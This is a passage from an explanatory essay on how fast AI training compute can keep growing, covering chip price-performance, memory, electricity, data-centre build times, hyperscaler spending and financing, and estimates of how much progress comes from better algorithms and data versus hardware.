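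This helps settle part of the disagreement with Dettmers, who attributed the gains since 2018 to one-off features such as shorter number formats. Those formats cannot explain the 49% growth rate because the measure excludes them.

Epoch AI then adds up the performance of all the chips sold in a quarter and divides it by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars, so chips that sell more count for more. The result rose from about 560 billion bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 to 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025. A trend fitted to all 12 quarters gives growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40%.

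The growth came in steps because buyers switch from one generation of chips to the next. Until mid-2024 they spent most of their money on H100s, whose price fell only from about $30,000 to $28,000, so performance per dollar grew by 6% a year. Nvidia's Blackwell chips cost more but offered about 1.8 to 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar. As buyers switched to them, average performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year.

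Dettmers's claim that chips have plateaued fits the early 2020s better than the years since. In 2023 the H100 was only about 27% better value than its predecessor, the A100. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 from 2016, or about 49% more each year. That includes a one-time gain from matrix instructions, which the P100 did not have.

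The estimate uses peak speeds and purchase prices, so it leaves out the cost of buildings and electricity, as well as what developers pay to rent chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% that year because supply was tight. A dollar therefore bought renters less computing in 2026, even though the chips themselves were better value.

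### How long a tenfold increase takes

The number of years training compute takes to grow tenfold is log 10 divided by the log of the yearly growth factor. The next table applies this formula to three of Epoch AI's growth rates. It also shows the time for a 70-fold increase, which is how much Ord estimates compute grew from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

| Growth per year | What has to happen | Years for 10-fold | Years for 70-fold |
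|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | Frontier developers keep raising their spending much faster than the industry | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 2.5-fold | Frontier developers can no longer take a larger share of the chips | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| 1.49-fold | Total spending on chips also stops growing | 5.8 | 10.7 |

If a clearly better model requires a 70-fold increase in computing power, the wait for one grows from under three years to more than ten when spending levels off, unless developers find other ways to improve models.

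These calculations make several simplifications:

- They treat each growth rate as exact. The 90% interval for performance per dollar gives between 4.5 and 7.5 years for tenfold growth at the slowest pace.
- They assume that the largest training run always takes the same number of days and the same share of a developer's chips.
- The slowest case counts only new chips, but developers can keep using old ones. If purchases of compute had been growing 2.5-fold a year and spending then levelled off, the total stock would grow tenfold in about 4.5 years, provided that no chips wore out.
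- They leave out shorter number formats. A single doubling of speed from 4-bit training would save about 1.7 years at the slowest pace.
- They also leave out better algorithms.

How soon growth falls from the first rate to the second depends on how many chips frontier developers already use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute used less than half. The rest ran things like recommendation systems, image generators and other companies' language models.

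If the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than the industry that supplies them.

For them to keep growing fourfold a year at that point, the whole industry's spending on chips would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year (4 ÷ 1.49). If spending on AI infrastructure were $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI puts $1 trillion at almost 1% of world output and concludes that such growth would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy.

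A single training run has more room to grow, because it uses only part of one company's chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s in January 2026. If all of them trained one model for 100 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would perform about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is about 100 times the compute that Elon Musk's company xAI used to train Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of. But if the largest run grows fivefold a year and chip supply grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of the world's chips would double every year and reach 100% within about seven years.

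The 2.5-fold rate may not last either. The computing power of chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant, and any slowdown may have come from buyers waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

### Smaller and cheaper transistors

Over about 50 years, the number of transistors per square millimetre on the most advanced chips doubled roughly every two and a half years. The densest chips on sale in late 2025 were only about 35% denser than Apple's M1 from 2020, whereas the earlier trend would have quadrupled density over those five years. This comparison slightly understates progress, because the M1 was ahead of the trend and the next generation of chips had just entered production.

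Static memory (SRAM), which sits on the same piece of silicon as the processor, is shrinking even more slowly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips, and Intel each claim an improvement of just under 20% for their newest process. In the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, the chip industry's shared forecast, the date when half the distance between neighbouring wires reaches 8 nanometres has moved from 2028 to 2033. This is partly because engineers have found other ways to fit more onto a chip, such as moving the power wiring to the back.

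In *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Epoch AI based a forecast on the physical limit to shrinking transistors. Its model used data on 1,948 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021, and explained almost all of their progress by transistor size and the number of cores (the small processors that work in parallel on a GPU). The model assumed that transistors could not shrink below about 0.7 nanometres, roughly the size of a silicon atom, and that each core would always need some minimum number of transistors. The median dates for reaching these limits were 2030 and 2033. Epoch AI forecast that GPUs would stop improving between 2027 and 2035, at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second.

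It is too early to say whether this forecast was right. The H100, at about 66 trillion operations per second, is still below the predicted range. But the forecast left out the matrix circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI. With those circuits and 8-bit numbers, the H100 already reaches twice the top of the range. The forecast also didn't account for stacking circuits in layers. Even if ordinary arithmetic reaches a limit when predicted, we could infer little from that about when AI chips will stop improving.

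Denser transistors are not necessarily cheaper. If a new process fits 35% more transistors on a silicon wafer but the wafer costs 35% more, each transistor costs the same. This matters less for AI chips than for most others, because silicon is a small part of their price. A leading-edge wafer cost about $20,000 in 2021, and about 60 of the largest printable chips fit on one. Even if half of them are faulty, the silicon costs less than $700 per working chip. Doubling that cost would add only about 2% to the price of a $30,000 GPU. Most of the price goes to memory, packaging, development and the seller's profit.

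AI chip prices could fall somewhat without better transistors if sellers took less profit. According to Epoch AI, Google's TPU v6e, priced at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, gives about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average AI chip bought at the end of 2025. Part of that difference is Nvidia's margin, which competition could reduce. But competition can remove that margin only once, so this could not sustain growth for long.

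### Packaging and memory

A finished AI chip combines one or more processor dies with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which can deliver data fast enough to keep the processor working. Joining these parts is called advanced packaging. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that packaging and HBM limited GPU production more than the supply of processor dies did. The two million H100 GPUs expected that year would use only about 5% of the capacity of the TSMC process that makes their dies.

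Chip manufacturers have been able to expand packaging capacity. TSMC planned to increase its capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month in December 2023 to about 34,000 a month in December 2024, and then by 60% a year until 2026. On that basis, Epoch AI expected AI chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year.

A single supplier can expand quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. Because the new chips were also faster, the total computing power shipped doubled. Packaging may still limit the industry as a whole, since one company may gain capacity that another loses.

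Memory is harder to expand. HBM consists of stacked dynamic memory (DRAM), which stores each bit as a small electric charge. The component that holds the charge can hardly shrink further without losing data, so the density of DRAM now doubles only about once a decade. Manufacturers have to meet most new demand by building more factories or making less of something else.

SK Hynix, then the leading HBM maker, projected that demand for HBM would grow by 60% a year. If density improves by 7% a year, manufacturers need to devote about 50% more capacity to HBM every year to meet that demand. In 2024 much of that capacity came from production lines that had been making ordinary memory for computers and phones. Manufacturers can keep converting these lines for a while, but this makes ordinary memory scarcer and more expensive.

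This had already changed prices by 2026. *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies saw DRAM makers with unprecedented power to raise prices. Only three large DRAM makers remain. If they charge more for memory, AI chips cost more, and performance per dollar grows more slowly even if Nvidia's designs keep improving.

A new kind of memory could remove this limit, but the record so far is discouraging. In 2021 engineers had many candidates for replacing DRAM, including one that stores data by moving carbon nanotubes. There has been little news of most of them since, and its makers have abandoned 3D XPoint, which had already reached the market. The industry's main hope is now a version of DRAM with many layers of cells on one chip.

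### Electricity

Epoch AI's 2024 study expected electric power to limit AI training before anything else did. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta that took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on chips with a power supply of 27 megawatts. It then considered a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, which is 5,000 times as large. Better chips would use a quarter of the energy per operation, 8-bit numbers would halve it again, and the run could last three times as long. Together, these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24:

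27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 6 gigawatts

The United States produced an average of 477 gigawatts of electricity in 2023, which is enough overall, but delivering several gigawatts to one place is difficult.

The largest AI data centre in late 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had close to one gigawatt of power capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continues, the largest site will reach six gigawatts around the end of 2028. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity doubled even faster, every seven months, because each new generation of chips performs more computation per watt.

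But Epoch AI estimates that AI companies split their power roughly equally among training, experiments and inference. At that ratio, a developer that used six gigawatts for one training run would need about 18 in total. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number for 2027. A company can shift capacity to training for a few months, but only by serving fewer customers or running fewer experiments.

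The 2024 study also found that developers could afford to build their own power stations. Building and running a gas plant would cost at most about $6,000 for each $30,000 H100, adding 20% to the cost of the hardware. This would rise to about 40% by 2030 because chips get cheaper faster than they get more efficient.

Delays in getting electricity are harder to overcome than its cost. New gas and solar plants can take less than two years to build, but transmission lines typically take about ten. New power stations in the United States have recently waited an average of five years to connect to the grid. A developer can avoid some of this delay by building a gas plant next to its data centre, if it can get the turbines and a pipeline.

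### Construction time

Larger data centres also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* cites xAI's first Colossus site, which held more than 100,000 GPUs and took only 122 days to build. Typical projects of that size take one to two years, and sites of more than a gigawatt usually take several.

Longer projects slow the growth of computing power if a company waits for one model's results before committing to the next site. Suppose each new site has ten times the computing capacity of the last, takes two years to build, and then trains a model for six months. A company that waits for the results increases its capacity per site tenfold every two and a half years, or about 2.5-fold a year. It can grow faster by starting the next site early, but then it has to commit billions of dollars before it knows whether the previous increase was worthwhile.

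So far, companies have mostly chosen to start early, and some projects have moved faster than expected. The study of lead times projected that Meta's Hyperion site would have more than 1.5 gigawatts of capacity in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects the site to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, about 2.5 times as much as the largest site in November 2026. It also estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build.

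Still, a 2.5-fold increase in 14 months means doubling about every 11 months, compared with every seven months recently. If no other company builds something larger by then, growth at single sites will have slowed. Developers might compensate by training one model across several sites. Epoch AI's 2024 study found this technically feasible, and Google had reportedly done it for one of its Gemini models.

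Outside suppliers' delays in delivering capacity also led Microsoft to cut its planned capital spending for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

### How much money is left

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta's combined capital spending (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers) was more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. They planned to spend $720–740 billion for the full year. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) put AI's share of capital spending at about 75% for a similar group of companies.

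Analysts' average forecast for 2026 spending rose from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026). Predictions that spending will soon level off have often been wrong, so they deserve some caution.

However, the companies are spending nearly all the cash their businesses bring in. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that capital spending at these four companies and Oracle was growing by 70% a year, while their operating cash flow was growing by only 23%. If those trends continued, spending would exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

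That prediction was close. The Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026) adds up the first nine months of the year for the four companies without Oracle:

| First nine months | Operating cash flow | Capital spending | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $401.7 billion | $257.4 billion | $144.3 billion |
| 2026 | $498 billion | $496.7 billion | $1.3 billion |

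Oracle was already spending more than it took in, so including it would probably make the 2026 total negative. Epoch AI's trend implied that spending at Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed its operating cash flow starting in early 2027, but Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reports that spending was already higher in the second and third quarters of 2026, by $9.1 billion in the third.

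The companies do not have to stop, because they remain profitable and can borrow or sell shares. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that the five companies issued $218 billion in bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Alphabet had raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. But faster growth now depends on persuading outside investors, who can change their minds more quickly than a company can cancel a half-built data centre.

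Frontier developers rely on outside money even more, because they rent most of their computing power from companies that have to finance it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Its plans for 2027 imply about ten gigawatts more computing capacity than it had at the end of 2025. The Information cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that one gigawatt can cost up to $50 billion, so the added capacity could cost as much as $500 billion.

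Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit, using Anthropic as a test case. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure programme, although its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders have since provided or promised almost all of that amount. The largest part is $34.5 billion for Google's TPUs. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the debt.

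Lenders took into account the risk that Anthropic might not pay. Broadcom guaranteed $30 billion of the debt, and investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of it. They demanded 8.5% on another $4.5 billion that had no guarantee. That rate is higher partly because the guaranteed lenders also get their money back first.

This arrangement makes borrowing cheaper, but it moves the risk to Broadcom. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would lose an important user of its chips and could owe up to $29 billion at the same time. A supplier can make only so many promises of this size before lenders doubt the supplier too. The example therefore supports Epoch AI's conclusion for the next few years better than it supports unlimited growth.

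Other evidence from 2026 suggests that supply was a tighter limit than money. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not have enough servers for its paying customers, who ran into usage limits and outages. Rising rental prices and Microsoft's late deliveries also fit this explanation.

Money could become the tighter limit around the end of the decade. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending by the largest cloud companies rising from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. If chips keep the same share of spending and performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, the compute these companies buy would grow about 2.1-fold in 2027 and then only about 1.5-fold a year, close to the slowest case in the example.

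Analysts' long-range forecasts often flatten out because nobody has firm plans for those years, so a flat forecast is weak evidence that spending will stop growing. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* reaches a similar result by different reasoning. It argues that funding cannot sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success, and that repeating this decade's increase would then take until about 2050. Epoch AI's figures give much the same date, since the compute used for the largest language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, and another 10,000-fold increase at 1.49-fold a year would take 23 years.

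### Checking the forecast for 2030

Epoch AI concluded in a 2024 study that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Such a run would exceed GPT-4's training compute by about as much as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. Epoch AI assumed that training compute would grow fourfold a year.

Growth was on schedule at first. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 25 times as much, which is almost exactly fourfold growth a year. Companies have not disclosed enough about later models to tell whether growth has stayed on schedule.

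Chip production is ahead of what the forecast requires. Epoch AI calculated that the training run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. It also estimated that one developer might have about a fifth of the world's supply, so the world would need about 100 million. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 100 million in late 2027. Even if spending on chips stays at its 2025 level and only performance per dollar improves, the stock will pass 100 million in 2028.

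The study also considered two other limits, communication between chips and the supply of training data. Each training step has to finish before the next can start, so the time chips spend waiting for data from one another would prevent runs larger than about 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP, well above the forecast. The study estimated that all the text on the indexed web would support a run of at most about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than half the forecast size. To reach the forecast size, developers would have to add images, video or text written by AI models, or spend more of the compute on reinforcement learning, which does not need more web pages.

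*AI in 2030*, a later study by Epoch AI, still expected growth to continue to the end of the decade. It listed a change in investor sentiment, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely causes of a slowdown. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports another Epoch AI projection, from April 2025, that if existing trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would cost $200 billion and need nine gigawatts of power.

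Whether the 2030 forecast comes true now depends mainly on how much of the world's computing power one developer can devote to one model. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 400 times as large as Grok 4's. If training runs grow fivefold a year from Grok 4, a developer would reach that size in spring 2029, and at fourfold growth in late 2029. If they grow only as fast as the chip supply, it would take until early 2032, and if spending stays flat, until about 2040.

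## How much progress comes from computing power and how much from ideas

Forecasts of training compute leave out improvements in method. If developers learn to get the same result with a third of the arithmetic, they need a third of the chips, so slower growth in hardware slows AI progress less. The size of this effect depends on how quickly methods improve and whether they would keep improving without ever-larger computers.

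### Measuring ideas in units of compute

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by fixing a level of performance and tracking how much compute it takes to reach that level in different years. Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year (5 × 3). On a logarithmic scale, the share that comes from computing power is:

log 5 ÷ log 15 ≈ 59%

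Computing power supplies 59% of progress, and better methods supply the other 41%. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, computing power's share falls to 47%, and if it grows only 1.5-fold, the share rises to 80%. Researchers know fairly well how fast computing power grows, so the split depends mostly on their estimate of efficiency growth. The calculation also assumes that the two factors are independent, and some recent experiments suggest they are not.

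### From image recognition to language models

An early estimate came from image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) calculated how much compute later networks needed to match the accuracy AlexNet reached in 2012. They re-implemented 15 popular open-source models, according to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*. By 2019 the compute required had fallen 44-fold, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Moore's law, a doubling every two years, would give only about an 11-fold gain over those seven years.

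Epoch AI objects that the result is sensitive to the level of performance one chooses. Suppose an older and a newer method need these amounts of compute:

| Accuracy | Older method | Newer method | Apparent gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 units | 5 units | 2-fold |
| 70% | 1,000 units | 50 units | 20-fold |
| 80% | Never gets there | 500 units | Infinite |

A new idea seems to matter little when the target is easy, because the older method can reach it with slightly more compute, but seems to account for all the progress when the target is hard.

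Hernandez and Brown thought the 44-fold figure might be far too low, because it counts savings only on something AI could already do in 2012. Work that first makes an ability possible would count as an astronomically large gain, because older methods might have needed an impossible amount of compute.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated how quickly better algorithms reduced the compute that language models need, using data on hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. They started from the Chinchilla formula, in which a model's loss depends on its size and the amount of training text. They assumed that each year of progress has the same effect as multiplying each of these quantities by a fixed factor, and chose the factors that best fitted the data. On their central estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about threefold a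 year, or roughly 22,000-fold over the period.

Anson Ho, the study's lead author, later described its weaknesses in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the 95% interval for the rate runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

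### Newer estimates

AI models go from failing a test to getting nearly full marks within a few years or even months, so a single test can't track progress for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. It places each model's capability and each test's difficulty on the same scale, so that a model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

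They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b represents the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models within three generations of Llama, Meta's family of language models, because the models in each generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so one year of better methods was worth as much as multiplying compute by:

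e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The capability of leading models rose by about 0.55 a year in total, so better methods supplied a little over half of the improvement. But the result depends heavily on which Llama models are used. The estimated efficiency gain is about fivefold a year with the first generation, fourfold with the second and 20-fold with Llama 3.1. With statistical error included, the range is 1-fold to 50-fold. Extra compute seemed to help the Llama 3.1 models less, which raises the share of the general improvement attributed to methods. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the 20-fold figure but had no strong reason to leave it out.

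The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, gives a much higher estimate. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that used their training compute most efficiently. It estimates that efficiency rose 16-fold to 60-fold a year, including gains from post-training, the stage after pre-training that includes reinforcement learning.

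Catch-up progress is the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. Followers have an advantage because they can use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took 3% of the compute to train. That figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. If a developer spends 10²⁶ FLOP on a large model and 10²⁴ on a small one that imitates it, counting only the small model gives a hundredfold saving. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but it doesn't let a frontier developer reach a level that no model has reached.

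Trend lines fitted to only a few models can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly gain continued for a year, efficiency would grow 5¹²-fold, or about 244 million-fold. Newer models may also have had more practice on the tests, which would make them look more efficient than they are at other work.

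The following table shows what each estimate implies for the split if training compute grows fivefold a year:

| Estimate | Growth in efficiency per year | Computing power's share |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1.7-fold | 75% |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold (1.5 to 64) | 59% (28% to 80%) |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 47% (29% to 100%) |
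| MIRI's catch-up estimate | 16-fold to 60-fold | 28% to 37% |

Ho's own best guess, including post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. He adds that his answer might change from day to day.

The older estimates have a large gap because they leave out post-training. Ho cites an earlier calculation that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering, gained about as much on some tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. Reasoning models may explain why capability has recently grown faster. Ho and colleagues found that leading models improved by 0.35 a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 a year after it, and every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. However, their method for detecting acceleration is unreliable. In simulations with no real acceleration, it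 falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

### Cheaper answers are a different measure

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures what users pay to run a model rather than what developers spend to train it. Its largest sample had 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Among models with the best results for their price, the cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of five to ten per year between 2024 and 2025.

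Some of that fall in prices came from cheaper chips and from competition, which forced companies to accept smaller profits, rather than from new ideas. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so no seller can charge much more than the cost of the hardware. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a gain of about threefold a year that they attribute to better algorithms. Prices fell 31-fold a year for the best-performing group but only 1.7-fold for the weakest.

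*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this threefold gain matches the 2024 estimate only by coincidence. The 2024 estimate is for training compute, while the new figure is for inference compute, which distillation can reduce even if training a leading model takes as much compute as before. A company could use more compute in training to produce a smaller model that takes less to run, which would lower training efficiency while raising inference efficiency.

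### Better data or better algorithms

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually include gains from better training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists data separately from algorithms and compute, which makes sense if a developer can run out of one and not the others.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that most of the gain credited to algorithms comes from better data. Developers used to train on raw web pages and now filter them heavily, add text that other models have written and pay specialist companies for examples. Millidge also sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more, such as new kinds of attention and Muon, a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights).

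Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on different combinations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the text collections ranged from a small set of web pages that Reddit users had recommended to a large set that a trained program had filtered for usefulness. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold.

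Patel and Han estimate that the two improvements together gave a 1.57-fold gain a year, or about 15-fold over six years. This is much less than the 44-fold gain that comes from multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold. At the 1.57-fold rate, computing power would account for 78% of the growth in effective compute.

They warn against concluding that work on models hardly mattered. As training runs grow, calculations become unstable and memory runs out. Much of the research on models went into preventing such failures, which made larger amounts of compute usable. Comparisons between small models can't show this benefit. Filtering out low-quality text may also matter less at the frontier, because large models can absorb text that would take up too much of a small model's capacity, and they may be better off with more of it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent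 Algorithms* cites a paper which found that filtering helps at small scale but that, with enough compute, no filtering works best.

Developers also can't repeat this gain from filtering indefinitely, because most of the collections in the experiment were selected from the same finite archive of web pages.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which innovations produced the 22,000-fold gain. They compared modern Transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a common kind of language model before 2017. An LSTM reads one word at a time, whereas a Transformer can process all the words in a training passage at once.

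They began with ablation experiments, replacing one part of a small modern model with its older equivalent and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. They tested the optimiser, the way the model keeps track of word order, and several other parts. Most changes were worth less than a factor of 2. The separate gains over the LSTM multiply to 21.7, but a model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, because some of the improvements partly do the same job.

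Gundlach and colleagues then took figures from other papers for three improvements they had not tested: mixture of experts (2-fold), better data (3-fold) and better ways of splitting text into pieces (about 1.6-fold). These brought the total to about 76-fold, still nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

The explanation they propose is that some innovations help more as models get larger. To test this, they trained three kinds of model at many sizes, up to about 29 million adjustable numbers: an LSTM, a modern Transformer and a "retro" Transformer without several improvements made after 2017. For each kind they measured how quickly the loss above the unavoidable minimum fell as compute grew:

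| Model | Exponent | Fall in removable loss with 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 14% |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 | 19% |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 19% |

The two Transformers improve with scale at nearly the same rate, so the later changes help about equally at any size. But the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. It was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching a fairly easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. If these trends continue, the advantage was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 and 352-fold at the scale of 2023.

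The change from Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size to the Chinchilla rule also helps more at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that it was worth about 3.7-fold by 2023, assuming developers had followed each rule in turn. The innovations that help equally at any scale were worth 2.6-fold, so the total is:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

Their more exact estimate of the efficiency gain is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent innovations account for 88% of that gain. For a developer limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP throughout the period, efficiency may have grown only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold increase that Moore's law gives over ten years.

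Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year for compute in notable models. Combined with the figures above, this means compute accounts for about 66% of the growth in effective compute, the two scale-dependent innovations for about 30%, and all other ideas for about 4%. Small developers would still have got part of the 30%, because Transformers beat LSTMs even in the smallest tests.

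#### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest LSTM took roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, while the 2023 result is for 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, over 100,000 times as much. Small errors in the exponents can therefore greatly change that result. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. The two scale-dependent innovations still accounted for the largest part of the gain. The LSTM might also scale better with more careful tuning, which few people have attempted.

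Other evidence suggests that they underestimate the role of scale. They treated mixture of experts as a constant 2-fold gain, but Forethought points to two studies in which the gain from mixture of experts grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP, which differ a lot but are both well above 2.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* considered changes in the exponents but dismissed them as negligible because including them did not improve the fit. That may be because compute rose almost every year, which makes a gain that grows with compute hard to distinguish from one that grows with time in the historical data. Experiments can vary compute while keeping the method the same.

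Ho finds the case for scale dependence persuasive but incomplete. He notes that models improved in the year before he wrote even though training compute grew little, and that better data explains this more easily than scale dependence does.

#### Progress compared with what?

If an innovation's advantage grows with compute, measured progress also depends on the older method one chooses for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that discovers nothing new and trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, with more compute each time. Its efficiency grows by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but it shows no progress compared with an ordinary Transformer, because it is always twice as efficient.

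A measured improvement of several-fold a year is therefore weak evidence that researchers keep finding new ideas, because much of it could come from applying more compute to a few old ones.

### What slower growth in compute would do

If part of algorithmic progress depends on hardware, it would offset a hardware slowdown less than the simple sum implies. The next table shows what would happen if spending on chips leveled off and compute grew only 1.49-fold a year, the rate at which performance per dollar improves. In this scenario, compute previously grew fivefold a year while efficiency tripled, and the scale-dependent part of the efficiency gain slows in proportion to compute growth, on a logarithmic scale.

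| Part of the efficiency gain that depends on scale | Growth in efficiency per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Years for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0-fold | 4.5-fold | 1.5 |
| Half | 2.0-fold | 3.0-fold | 2.1 |
| All | 1.3-fold | 2.0-fold | 3.4 |

Before the slowdown, a tenfold increase took about ten months. With growth in physical compute alone, it would take 5.8 years. Better methods shorten that considerably even in the worst case, but the increase still takes more than twice as long as it would if those methods worked equally well at any scale.

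Researchers may also find new methods that give large gains without more compute, or one that improves on the Transformer as much as the Transformer improved on the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues note that such changes are rare and that most of the progress they measured came from one of them, so an average rate is little help in predicting when the next will come.

### Whether finding ideas takes large computers

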